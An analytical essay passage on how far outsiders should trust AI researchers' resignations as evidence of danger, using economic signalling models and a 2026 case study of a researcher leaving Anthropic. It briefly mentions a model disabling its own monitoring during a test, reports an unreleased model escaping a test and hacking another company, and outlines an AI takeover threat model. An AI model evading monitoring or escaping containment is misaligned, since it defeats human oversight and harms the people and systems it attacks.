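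The limit of 4 assumes that researchers are either concerned or not. If a few insiders have seen much more alarming evidence than their colleagues, they might be the only ones who refuse at a high price, since refusing at a higher price requires a higher *p*. The limit would then depend on the strength of their evidence, but no price could raise the ratio above that of the strongest evidence any researcher had seen.

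Expertise adds little if almost any system would alarm the expert. A veteran safety researcher might be concerned about 90 percent of dangerous systems and 70 percent of safe ones. At the original rates of refusal, that researcher's ratio would be about 1.25, barely higher than the accountant's.

### Why a crowd may not make up for weak information

The concerns of a thousand laypeople might be strong evidence even if one layperson's concern is weak evidence. Seven laypeople who became concerned independently would carry about as much weight as one concerned insider, because a layperson's likelihood ratio of 1.22, raised to the seventh power, is about 4, the insider's ratio. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet made a similar argument for majority voting. If people err independently and each is right 55 percent of the time, the majority in a group of about 70 will be right about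 80 percent of the time, as often as the insider. The majority in a group of 1,001 will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Economists since Susanne Lohmann have modeled protest as a way of pooling scattered information. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, found that protest conveys nothing to a decision maker if each person's information is too imprecise, however many informed people there are. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, give a version of this result with a fixed number of citizens.

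A legislature must decide whether to pause AI development. Everyone initially thinks danger and safety are equally likely. The legislature will order a pause only if it comes to think danger is at least 75 percent likely, while citizens want one if danger is at least 25 percent likely. Each of the 1,000 citizens has a private impression that is right 55 percent of the time. Citizens lose nothing by protesting, and the legislature counts the protesters before deciding.

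Suppose first that the worried citizens protest and the rest stay at home. Each protester then multiplies the odds of danger by 55/45, and each person at home divides them by the same ratio. The legislature acts only if at least 503 of the 1,000 citizens protest. With 503 protesters, the probability of danger is 77 percent.

A citizen whose own impression is reassuring can change the decision by protesting only if exactly 502 of the other 999 protest, because one more protester then tips it. (Economists call a citizen in that position *pivotal*.) The citizen should therefore decide as if that were the case. If 502 other people are worried and 497 are not, danger is 69 percent likely even given the citizen's own reassuring impression. That is far above 25 percent, so the citizen should protest. Every other unworried citizen can reason the same way, so all 1,000 would march whether or not the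 danger was real, and the legislature would have no reason to take notice.

Adding more citizens would not help. Even with a million, the legislature would still need protesters to outnumber non-protesters by six, and citizens who weren't worried would still conclude that they should protest.

The number of protesters can remain informative with three insiders who are each right 80 percent of the time, even though it cannot with a million laypeople. If two insiders protest and one does not, danger is 80 percent likely and the legislature acts. An unworried insider's protest would therefore change the outcome only if exactly one of the other two protests. In that case the other two insiders' assessments cancel out, leaving the unworried insider's own, which puts danger at 20 percent. That is below the 25 percent threshold, so the unworried insider stays at home and does not distort the count.

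In general, if each person is right with probability *r*, protest can be informative only if

(*r*/(1 − *r*))² ≥ odds at which the legislature would act ÷ odds at which citizens would want it to

In the example, the right-hand side is 3 divided by 1/3, or 9, so *r* must be at least 75 percent. The left-hand side is only 1.5 for laypeople, whose *r* is 55 percent, but 16 for insiders, whose *r* is 80 percent. The left-hand side includes a square because the unworried citizen's view of the danger differs from the legislature's by two people's impressions. The citizen counts one protester fewer than the legislature would see and adds a reassuring impression that the legislature would not know about.

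The problem arises because the legislature is free to decide after it sees the turnout. Battaglini and colleagues explain that if a decision maker could commit in advance to act on a given turnout, the protest would become something like an election, and elections generally do pool information. If 501 protesters automatically triggered a pause and nearly everyone protested out of caution, a turnout of only 501 would be a sign of safety, so unworried citizens would have a reason to stay at home. A legislature that is free to choose would instead respond to such widespread caution by requiring a larger turnout.

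McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, studied binding votes among people who want the same outcome but differ in expertise. Some of the less informed abstain to defer to those who know more. But even in very large electorates, people with below-average expertise often still vote, and this improves the result. A layperson who says nothing about AI may likewise be deferring to people who know more.

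Battaglini's result applies most directly to protests that require no sacrifice from people who want only to change a decision. Battaglini and colleagues note that requiring a sacrifice makes signaling easier because it helps to separate people with different information. But in a large crowd each person's chance of tipping the decision is tiny, so someone who cared only about the decision would not make any noticeable sacrifice to join. People who do must have some other reason, such as conscience. They may also be overconfident, and people who trust their own impressions too much can make a protest informative by acting on them. Subjects in Battaglini and colleagues' experiments also protested more informatively than the theory predicts.

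A researcher who resigns to avoid complicity also acts on their own assessment. They don't ask how many others would have to resign before one more resignation made a difference, so the argument about the pivotal protester does not apply. The precision of their assessment still limits how much others can learn from the resignation.

A protest that would otherwise be uninformative can also become informative if people share what they know before acting. A group that does this and then acts together behaves like one person with a more precise impression, so an unworried group has better grounds for not protesting. This becomes easier as the group grows, but the decision maker then sees fewer independent judgments. Ten researchers who compare notes and refuse together may therefore be more reliable than any one of them, but outsiders should not count their refusal as ten independent judgments.

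### What expertise and access each contribute

Goldman points out that a juror who did not see a crime can still judge an eyewitness by finding out whether the witness was at the scene and testing the witness's eyesight. For an AI researcher, being at the scene corresponds to *access*, such as seeing unpublished test results, internal messages or the system itself. Eyesight corresponds to *expertise*, the ability to interpret such evidence. Someone may have only one of the two, like a university professor with no access or a lab's office manager with no expertise. How much each matters depends on what the refuser claims.

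Judging a hidden test result takes both access and expertise. If a departing researcher reports that an unreleased model disabled its own monitoring during a test, only someone with access could know that it happened, and only someone with expertise could tell deliberate evasion from a fault in the test. A colleague on another team may be just as expert but have only heard about the result secondhand. Goldman compares such cases to rumors, which don't become more credible when more people who never saw the facts repeat them.

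The credibility of a claim about a company's conduct depends mainly on the witness's access. Suppose the charge is that managers cut a safety evaluation from six weeks to one to meet a launch date. The project coordinator who kept the calendar is at least as good a witness as the lab's most celebrated scientist. Expertise matters only for the further claim that one week was not enough. If the charge were that the lab had overstated its spending on safety, the best witness might be an accountant.

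Inside access helps less with forecasting human extinction. For AI to kill everyone within a decade, a lab would have to build a system capable of it, the system would have to try, and everyone else would have to fail to stop it. An outsider who puts these chances at 90, 50 and 50 percent, each assuming the previous step has happened, gets 22.5 percent overall. An insider who knows for certain that such a system is coming would raise this only to 25 percent. Inside access would help more if it gave evidence about whether the system would try. If unpublished tests justified raising that chance from 50 to 80 percent, the outsider's overall figure would rise to 36 percent. But the chance that governments, rival companies or the public would stop the system depends largely on things that nobody inside a lab can see.

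Expertise may not fill the gap. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases. The argument is about experts in general, and some kinds of AI forecast may be exceptions. It also concerns judgments, so it gives outsiders little reason to doubt an expert's report of what happened in a particular test.

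One resignation letter may contain all three kinds of claim. The writer has made the same sacrifice for each, but outsiders should still believe them to different degrees. The insider's figures of 80 and 20 percent might be appropriate for the test result, while the layperson's 55 and 45 percent might be more accurate for the forecast of extinction.

### How outsiders can judge what a refuser knows

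Outsiders usually can't tell whether an expert's conclusion follows from the evidence. Goldman lists five other things they could consider: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and assessments by other experts, interests and biases, and track records.

He thinks track records may be the best of these. A claim that only experts can assess today may later become one that anyone can check. In 2001 most people could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Outsiders can likewise check what a refuser predicted about AI systems that are now public. A good record of predicting what systems can do is weaker evidence that the refuser can predict whether a system will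 act against its developers.

Outsiders can use a debate to judge experts even when they can't follow the arguments. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman regards this as some sign that the first knows more. He is warier of quickness and polish, because a skilled debater can have both without knowing much. A refuser who has promised to keep a lab's secrets may leave an objection unanswered despite having a good answer, because they can't share it.

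Agreement among experts is useful only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show that a second expert's opinion adds nothing if that expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, even if the two sometimes disagree. Credentials have a related weakness, because the people who award them are partly certifying that a trainee accepts the field's existing beliefs.

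As evidence that interests can bias research, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A researcher with shares in an AI company has a similar reason to find its systems safe, and loses that reason by giving up the shares. But a bias can also affect a whole field. Goldman notes that researchers competing for money and recognition may habitually exaggerate their findings to outsiders. If AI safety researchers did this, a refuser could be sincere and still have learned to read weak evidence as strong.

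Goldman himself calls the position of novices "often daunting." *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and casts doubt on whether novices who try to assess experts' reliability will regularly end up with better-justified judgments. This worry is strongest when two scientists with similar careers have seen the same test result and disagree about what it means. Access is easier to check. A journalist who knows no machine learning can find out whether a refuser worked on the system, when they left, and whether they attended the meeting they describe. Outsiders can therefore better assess claims that depend mainly on the refuser having been present.

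### What laypeople know and researchers do not

The accountant's refusal was weak evidence because the question was whether an unreleased system was dangerous. Laypeople are better placed than researchers to answer other questions. Someone who lives beside a data center knows whether the noise keeps them awake, and a parent may have watched a chatbot's effect on a child. For claims like these, the figures of 80 and 20 percent might fit the neighbor or the parent, and 55 and 45 percent the researcher. Goldman mentions feminist epistemologists' argument that a community of experts that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather relevant evidence or see its significance. Protest by outsiders can bring that evidence to the community's attention.

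Laypeople also have a say in how much risk is worth taking. In the pause example, citizens wanted a pause at a 25 percent chance of danger and the legislature wanted one at 75 percent. No test of an AI system could settle which of them was right. A researcher who refuses may have strong views about how much risk is acceptable, but inside access gives them no special authority on that question.

Sacrifice plays a different role when the message is about what people want, because it can show how much they care. The political scientist LaGina Gause argues in *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022) that American legislators are more likely to support protesters for whom protesting is harder, such as people with little money or time to spare. Legislators can infer that such people would not have turned out over something they cared little about. *A Theory of Civil Disobedience* (Glaeser and Sunstein,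 2015) similarly argues that citizens who see others risk punishment by breaking the law in protest get a stronger sense of how intensely those people disapprove.

In the dollar model of refusal, a sacrifice is evidence of *p* times *G*, where *p* is the researcher's estimate of the danger and *G* is how much refusing is worth to them if the danger is real. Gause's legislators want to know how much their constituents care, which is close to *G*. Outsiders who want to know whether an AI system is dangerous need *p*, from someone whose estimate reflects the facts. A legislator could therefore be right to change a vote after laypeople make sacrifices to protest, without changing their own estimate of the danger.

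Protests can also bring out information that the protesters lack. Glaeser and Sunstein describe civil disobedience that aims to provoke the authorities into revealing their character. The protest has to be disruptive enough to draw a forceful response but mild enough that the public does not welcome that response. After Freddie Gray died in police custody in Baltimore in 2015, some protesters rioted and lost public sympathy, but the police also drew criticism for arresting peaceful demonstrators along with rioters. An AI company that answered a peaceful picket with threats would likewise give outsiders evidence about how it treats its critics, even if none of the picketers had inside access.

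## Other motives that weaken the inference

In the example of a lab about to train a new system, 10 percent of concerned insiders refuse, and so do 1 percent of insiders who are not concerned. That 1 percent is a guess at how often people leave for reasons of their own but blame the danger. If the true figure were 5 percent, the chance that an insider refuses would be:

if the danger is real: 80% × 10% + 20% × 5% = 9%

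if it is not: 20% × 10% + 80% × 5% = 6%

The likelihood ratio would fall from 2.9 to 1.5, so an outsider who initially put the probability of danger at 10 percent should raise it to only 14 percent instead of 25. The ratio would fall mostly because of added refusals when the system is safe, since most insiders are then unconcerned. Those insiders would account for 4 percentage points of the 6 percent refusal rate in that case, or two-thirds of the refusals.

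Departures for other motives weaken the inference only when they come with a warning. A researcher who leaves for a higher salary and says so has not refused, and misleads nobody. But danger is a more flattering reason to give than exhaustion or a lost argument with a manager, and some people who give it may half believe it.

### Why people with different beliefs take the same step

In the cost model, a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at *p* refuses if *pG* is at least *C*, where *G* is what refusing is worth if the danger is real and *C* is what it costs. Suppose that refusing also brings a gain, *F*, whether or not the danger is real. The researcher now refuses if

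*pG* + *F* ≥ *C*, or equivalently *p* ≥ (*C* − *F*)/*G*

The difference *C* − *F* is the researcher's *net sacrifice*. With *G* at $10 million, *C* at $1 million and no other gain, a refusal shows that *p* is at least 10 percent. If leaving also brings book sales, speaking invitations and admiration worth $0.9 million, a refusal shows only that *p* is at least 1 percent. The unworried researcher, who puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent, would then leave too.

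Several common motives lower *C*. Existing wealth or a better offer makes the lost pay matter less, and a burned-out researcher no longer wants the job. A quarrel with management makes the job less pleasant to keep, and the satisfaction of embarrassing the boss may add to *F*. Prior ideology affects the other side of the inequality by giving a person a high *p* or *G* regardless of what the lab's tests show.

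Outsiders could allow for *F* if they knew it, but they usually have to guess. Suppose they think a researcher is equally likely to be worried or unworried, and that half of each group would gain $0.9 million from fame while the other half would gain nothing. Every worried researcher leaves, and so do the unworried researchers who would gain from fame. Outsiders who see a refusal can then be only two-thirds confident that the researcher is worried, whereas without fame they could be certain.

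### Discounting for people who would act anyway

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, modeled how a rational leader should interpret a protest whose participants have different motives. Some extremists take part whatever they privately know, because they want to manipulate the decision. Other extremists stay away, hoping that a leader who learns nothing will decide in their favor. Moderates who are nearly indifferent between the policies also stay away, because the issue isn't worth the trouble. That leaves the activist moderates, who care enough to act but whose choice depends on what they know. The leader subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes policy if the remainder passes a threshold. If 300 people march and the leader expects 200 of them to be extremists, the remainder is 100.

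An AI lab could employ one person who would denounce any new system, another who would never refuse because they want the technology as soon as possible, and a third who may not care much either way. When a researcher leaves, outsiders learn about the system only if that researcher would have stayed had the tests gone well.

Lohmann's leader can subtract the expected number of people who would have acted anyway, because a crowd is large enough for averages to be useful. An outsider can't do this with a single refuser, who either would have left anyway or would not. The outsider has to account for other motives with a probability instead, such as the 1 or 5 percent in the example.

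In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), Lohmann later extended the approach to people who can act for or against the status quo, and found support for it in demonstrations for and against the Gulf War in San Francisco and Kansas City in early 1991. Researchers can also send costly signals in both directions. A professor who gives up tenure to join a lab may be showing confidence in its safety, though a large salary could also explain the move, just as fame could explain a refusal.

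### When nobody knows how many activists there are

Subtracting the people who would have acted anyway also requires a good estimate of their number. In *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024) study what happens without one. They call protests, petitions and polls "informal elections" because no rule sets in advance what a given turnout will lead to. In their model, a random number of activists join regardless of what they know, and the policymaker sees only the total turnout.

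Suppose that 1,000 citizens will march only if their private information worries them. On average, 600 of them march if the danger is real and 400 if it is not. Thousands of activists march as well. If the policymaker knows exactly how many activists are marching, their presence doesn't weaken the inference. If the standard deviation of their number is 100, a turnout equal to the average for a real danger is 7.4 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If the standard deviation is 400, a turnout equal to that average is only 1.13 times as likely.

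Uncertainty about activists can also discourage informed people from protesting. A policymaker who can't interpret the turnout is less likely to respond to it, so people who would have marched because of what they know have less reason to. Their absence makes the turnout even harder to interpret. Ekmekci and Lauermann find that for a policymaker who needs persuading, the information in a protest can drop suddenly to nothing once the noise passes a certain level. Likewise, after a series of resignations by people who were leaving anyway, a well-informed researcher could conclude that one more would persuade nobody.

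Requiring a sacrifice can make protest more informative. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, people who enjoy protesting take part whatever they know, and people who would find it very burdensome never do. Worried citizens are somewhat more willing to make the sacrifice than unworried ones, so some people between these extremes protest only if they are worried. Only their choices carry information. If protesting required no sacrifice and citizens' information were weak, nearly everyone would make the same choice, as in Battaglini's model of protest.

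Whether people join a protest depends on how much they must give up relative to how strongly they feel, so doubling everyone's commitment has the same effect as halving the sacrifice. If a protest that required no sacrifice would be uninformative, a very committed movement may therefore reveal as little as an apathetic one. For example, if everyone at a lab felt bound to resign at the slightest doubt, their many resignations would reveal little about any particular system.

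Politicians often try to discredit protests by questioning the protesters' motives. Ekmekci and Lauermann mention that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called the Gezi Park protesters looters. An employer also has reason to call a refuser disgruntled whether or not it is true, so the accusation alone is weak evidence. A job offer from another company, signed a month before the refuser first raised any concern, would be hard evidence of another motive.

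### When a skeptic's refusal is stronger evidence

A refusal seems more informative when it comes from someone who was not worried before, or who gains nothing from alarm. The table shows how these two separate advantages combine. As before, 10 percent of concerned people refuse. The columns give the percentage of unconcerned people who leave with a warning anyway, which is low when they gain nothing from alarm.

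| Researcher, and how often a dangerous or safe system concerns them | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily alarmed veteran (90% or 70%) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Original insider (80% or 20%) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Skeptic (40% or 5%) | 1.3 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The skeptic misses more than half of dangerous systems but is rarely concerned about a safe one. If the skeptic also has almost nothing to gain from alarm, the skeptic's refusal has a likelihood ratio of 6.8 and should raise an outsider's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 to 43 percent. The veteran's refusal barely changes that estimate, even if outsiders are nearly certain of the veteran's motives.

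But in the 5 percent column, the skeptic's refusal is weaker evidence than the original insider's. Skeptics are so rarely concerned that when one leaves with a warning, an unrelated motive is a likely explanation. An outsider who hears that a famous skeptic has resigned in alarm should therefore ask what other reasons the skeptic had for leaving before treating the change of mind as important.

To convey private information, a change of mind also has to result from something about the system. A researcher who changed their mind after reading a published book may be sincere, but their refusal reveals little that outsiders couldn't learn themselves. Outsiders would still lose a lot by ignoring everyone who was already worried, because worry about AI leads some people to become experts in its dangers. A refusal's value as a signal depends on whether the person's behavior has varied with the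 evidence, as it has for a researcher who worked on earlier risky systems but refuses to work on the next.

### What an admiring audience does to the signal

Spence's students differ in one hidden trait, so a well-chosen requirement sorts them. Researchers differ both in how seriously they take the danger and in how much they want others to think well of them. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyzes this kind of case. Each person has a "natural action," what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a "gaming ability," which governs how far they will depart from that action to make a good impression. In Frankel and Kartik's 2020 slides, gaming ability includes the private gain from making that impression as well as skill and willingness to cheat. When more depends on the impression, people's actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

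A simple version comes from a follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2021). Applied to researchers who can choose how much to give up, it reads:

visible sacrifice = *n* + *m* × *β* × *f*

Here *n* is what the researcher would give up if nobody were watching, *f* is how strongly the researcher responds to the prospect of admiration, and *m* is how much admiration is at stake. For each extra dollar of visible sacrifice, outsiders raise their estimate of *n* by *β* dollars. Let *n* and *f* be independent, with equal variance across researchers.

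If *m* is 2, *β* settles at one-half. The visible sacrifice is then *n* + *f*, and since the two parts vary equally, outsiders are right to attribute half of each extra dollar to *n*. If *m* is 10, *β* settles at one-fifth and the visible sacrifice is *n* + 2*f*. Doubling *f* quadruples its variance, so *n* accounts for only a fifth of the variation. A researcher with deep convictions and no interest in applause may give up as much as one with weak convictions who wants it badly, so outsiders can't tell them apart by the size of the sacrifice, however large it is.

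Frankel and Kartik point out that letting more observers see people's actions can leave the existing observers less well informed. A legislator might learn more from a resignation that only the legislature noticed than from one that donors, publishers and future employers also noticed.

Outsiders can reduce the problem by giving sacrifices less credit. With *m* at 2, if they could commit to a *β* of 0.42 instead of 0.5, researchers would have less reason to make sacrifices for show, *n* would account for 59 percent of the variation instead of 50, and outsiders' average squared error would fall by about 8 percent. But the commitment is hard to keep, because outsiders would be tempted to give sacrifices more credit once they were more sincere, and a journalist who gave them less credit would be competing with others who did not.

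Higher stakes do not always make a signal worse. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied Brazilian students who took the same standardized test either for school accountability, with little at stake for them, or for admission to the country's top universities. The admission exam had a wider gap between richer and poorer students' scores, which fits the idea that wealthy families pay for preparation, but its scores predicted college outcomes better. Stakes can also prompt sincere refusals, because a worried researcher who wants to persuade people has little reason to leave if nobody will listen.

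Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, give a similar account of good deeds such as volunteering and donating blood. An observer sees only the sum of a person's motives, which may include concern for the cause, material reward and the wish to look good. Observers could allow for the wish to look good if it were known and the same for everyone. Because people differ in how much they want to look good, publicity leads observers to discount good deeds. With no material reward, the model gives the equation above, with publicity in place of *m*. Increasing publicity from 2 to 10 cuts the weight that observers give to a good deed from one-half to one-fifth, so five times the publicity only doubles the extra good that people do to look good.

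An experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe shows how a reward can deter people by making their motives look suspect. Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would become blood donors. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment, but only 30 percent did when offered about $7, and 53 percent did when they could give the money to a cancer charity. Men's answers did not change significantly. A researcher who fears looking like a fame-seeker might similarly keep quiet, or might give away the proceeds of a book. But turning down a reward can also look like a bid for admiration.

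The reputation a researcher gains by leaving a controversial lab also depends on how many others leave. Suppose altruism is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the staff and the most altruistic people leave. If a tenth of the staff leave, their average altruism is 0.95, which is 0.45 above the general average, while the average for those who stay is only 0.05 below it. If nine-tenths leave, their average is only 0.05 above the general average, while the average for those who stay is 0.45 below it. In a circle where nearly everyone approves of leaving, a researcher may therefore leave mainly to avoid the shame of staying.

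### Why mixed motives do not cancel the evidence

Other motives make a refusal worthless as evidence only if unconcerned insiders refuse as often as concerned ones, which in the running example is 10 percent of the time. Many of these motives raise both rates, because concerned people also burn out and receive better offers. If burnout added 4 percentage points to each rate, 14 percent of concerned insiders and 5 percent of the others would refuse, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2.8.

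Bénabou and Tirole show the same effect for good deeds that some people do only because circumstances force them to or make it unusually easy. Suppose that only people whose altruism is above 0.8 would normally contribute, so that contributors average 0.9. If a random tenth of the population has to contribute regardless, the average among contributors drops to 0.76. Contributing is then weaker evidence of altruism, but the contributors' average is still well above the general average of 0.5.

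A person can also have several motives at once. A researcher who would lose $1 million by refusing, but gain $0.5 million from leaving for other reasons, still needs a *p* of at least 5 percent to refuse when *G* is $10 million. The unworried colleague, at 2 percent, would not refuse on the same terms. Learning that a refuser was tired of the job should lower an outsider's estimate of how worried they were, but not to zero.

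Some motives that seem unrelated to the danger may be connected with it. For example, managers who cut corners on safety may also quarrel more with their staff. If unconcerned insiders left with a warning 10 percent of the time when the system was dangerous and 5 percent when it was safe, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.7. And if a resentful employee discloses a genuine test report, outsiders can check it without knowing the employee's motive.

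### Clues to a refuser's motives

A clue is useful if it is more common among concerned refusers than among other refusers. Suppose that half of concerned refusers leave shortly before they would receive a large block of shares, while only a tenth of unconcerned refusers do. If, as before, 10 percent of concerned and 5 percent of unconcerned insiders refuse, then 5 percent of concerned and 0.5 percent of unconcerned insiders refuse just before the shares arrive. The likelihood ratio for these refusals is back to 2.9. For refusals at other times, the rates are 5 and 4.5 percent and the likelihood ratio is 1.07, which is almost no evidence.

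Timing can also connect a refusal to its stated cause. A researcher who leaves the week after an alarming test is more convincing than one who leaves the week after losing a promotion. Waiting for a bonus does not prove bad faith, since a worried researcher might reasonably wait a month for $1 million if a warning would do as much good then. The delay is harder to explain if the researcher says the danger is immediate.

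An expert's next job should be consistent with the warning they gave. Someone who says that nobody can safely build a certain kind of system, then joins a rival to build one, has undercut the claim. The same move would be consistent with a complaint that managers at one company ignored test results. A long period without work is some evidence that the expert didn't leave for a better offer, but burnout could explain it as well as alarm could.

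Statements an expert made before deciding to leave are harder to tailor for effect. A dated memo that raised the problem before any quarrel with management is evidence that the quarrel didn't cause the concern. If the expert was publicly optimistic for years, the refusal is less likely to come from a habit of alarm.

Outsiders can also look for statements that would lower the refuser's standing among likely admirers. A refuser who moves among critics of AI companies might say that the former employer handled one risk well, or that a popular claim about its models is false. Someone who wanted only applause would have little reason to say this, though a reputation for independence also wins admirers. Refusers who criticize their own side only in general terms may still be seeking approval, so it is more persuasive when they correct a specific error that had been helping their cause.

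## What departing AI researchers gave up

AI companies rarely disclose how many shares an individual employee holds, and people who resign tend to say more about their fears than about their finances. For each departure, outsiders can still ask what the person forfeited, kept and gained by leaving, what access they had, and what they claimed.

Shares make up most of the money at stake. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Sought-after researchers can earn far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic might go public at close to $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

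Shares usually *vest* over several years, meaning that employees own them outright only after working for a set time. A person who leaves normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Unvested shares are largely pay for work the person will no longer do, so their full value overstates the sacrifice. The sacrifice is larger when a block of shares is about to vest, because the person has already done most of the work for it.

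### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code. He was not known for raising alarms, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher," according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Coxon had read a book about the dangers of superintelligence at school and gone to work on AI anyway. He noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team began to leave, but he was not alarmed at first.

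Coxon moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks. Two months later, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic soon reported similar incidents, and by late August the research organization METR had revealed that the OpenAI incident was worse than people had first understood. Coxon took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving into safety work. He decided against it because, he said, "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race."

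That remark suggests Coxon refused on grounds of conscience, but he also wanted to persuade people. He gave the story to The Wall Street Journal before he posted it, and his post urged researchers at other labs to call for different conditions.

After four months he was one researcher among many and had little influence to lose, so his departure is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's managers listen to people with more standing.

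### What Coxon lost, kept and gained

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months too early to receive any shares, which begin to vest after six months. (TechSpot dates his move to Anthropic to July, which would put him four months short, but the profile's date of May fits his own account.) He has not said how many shares he would have received. At OpenAI's average rate, six months' worth would have come to $0.75 million. In the dollar model, refusing is worth $10 million to a researcher if the danger is real, so a researcher who gives up $0.75 million must put the chance of disaster at 7.5 percent or more. Coxon's true figures could be several times higher or lower.

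The timing of Coxon's exit is more informative than the sum he gave up. A researcher who was just tired of the job would have had good reason to stay until November. A worried one might have waited too, unless two months mattered, and Coxon thought time was short. He said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already," in a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. Publicity was another possible reason to hurry, since the escaped models were in the news and Coxon later credited timing for the attention his post received. His early exit is therefore good evidence that he wasn't just tired of the job, but weaker evidence that he wasn't seeking publicity.

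Coxon's larger sacrifice may be leaving the industry. Someone who earned shares at the OpenAI average and then took a job that offered none would give up $1.5 million a year for as long as they stayed away. This is an installment cost in Quek's sense, and in September outsiders could not tell how much he would end up giving up. He could return to a lab within a year, or he could still be doing modestly paid work in 2030, in which case the sacrifice will look much bigger than it did when he resigned.

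Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI. Nearly three years there at the average rate would have brought him more than $4 million, though he began on a six-month residency for newcomers and may have earned much less. Savings like that would make the loss of $0.75 million easier to bear. The shares also complicate his remark to Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." The remark is true of Anthropic, but his OpenAI shares would gain value if frightening people about AI advertises it, and lose value if the fear leads to strict rules. His proposal points toward a loss, because it would hold back OpenAI along with the other leading companies. In a TIME interview reprinted as The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that these companies should at minimum agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of powerful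 AI systems to build still more powerful ones.

Despite these losses, Coxon gained a reputation. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had a Wikipedia article within a day and would surely have more job options than the week before. He talked about writing independent commentary or joining an auditor or a regulator. He may also have gained standing with people he admired. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague whose forecasting work inspires him, had urged him toward the decision on a walk in Berkeley.

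An outsider should discount Coxon's resignation as evidence only for the fame he expected, since unexpected fame could not have influenced his choice. The exclusive suggests that he expected some, but his X account had fewer than a hundred followers when he posted, and he said the reaction exceeded anything he had prepared for. The next researcher to resign this way will have seen what happened to Coxon and will expect a larger reward, so giving up the same shares will be weaker evidence of worry.

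### Whether Coxon should have produced documents

Journalists soon complained that Coxon had given up his shares without giving the public anything to check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credited him for forfeiting the equity but called his post vague. Coxon had shared no emails or screenshots and had named no project that anyone could shut down. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, asked for "proof and receipts" of specific negligence so that someone could correct it, and predicted that general fear would produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed no new information about their practices. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, whom Willison (2026) quotes, objected to Coxon's reasoning, which he thought relied on "hand-wavy extrapolation into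 the future."

Coxon agrees that he is not a whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers already say in private. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) sets out his argument more exactly than most coverage did. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake. He also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

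Documents would help with some of these claims more than others. An email could show that a manager skipped a test last spring, but not that competition will lead managers to skip tests next year. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. When he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he evidently meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible, which outsiders can judge from public facts about as well as he can.

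His admission about Anthropic also makes him more believable. It removed the villain from the kind of story his critics like best, and someone who cared only about attention would have had reason to leave it out.

Coxon was much better placed to report what people inside the labs believe, because he had worked at two of them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately." Messages from the Slack channel where Anthropic's staff discuss their models might have been hard evidence for this, but he published none. Two senior colleagues did publicly back him within a day or so.

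Coxon's access counts for less as evidence about the danger itself. He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, and he pointed to AI's recent results in mathematics and to the Hugging Face hack, both of which the companies had already announced. An outsider who had already become more worried because of those events should not count them again because Coxon cited them. His resignation adds his interpretation of them, as someone who knows how these models are built, and anything he saw but did not describe. It is almost no evidence that products already on sale are dangerous, since he said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI is safe for people to use today.

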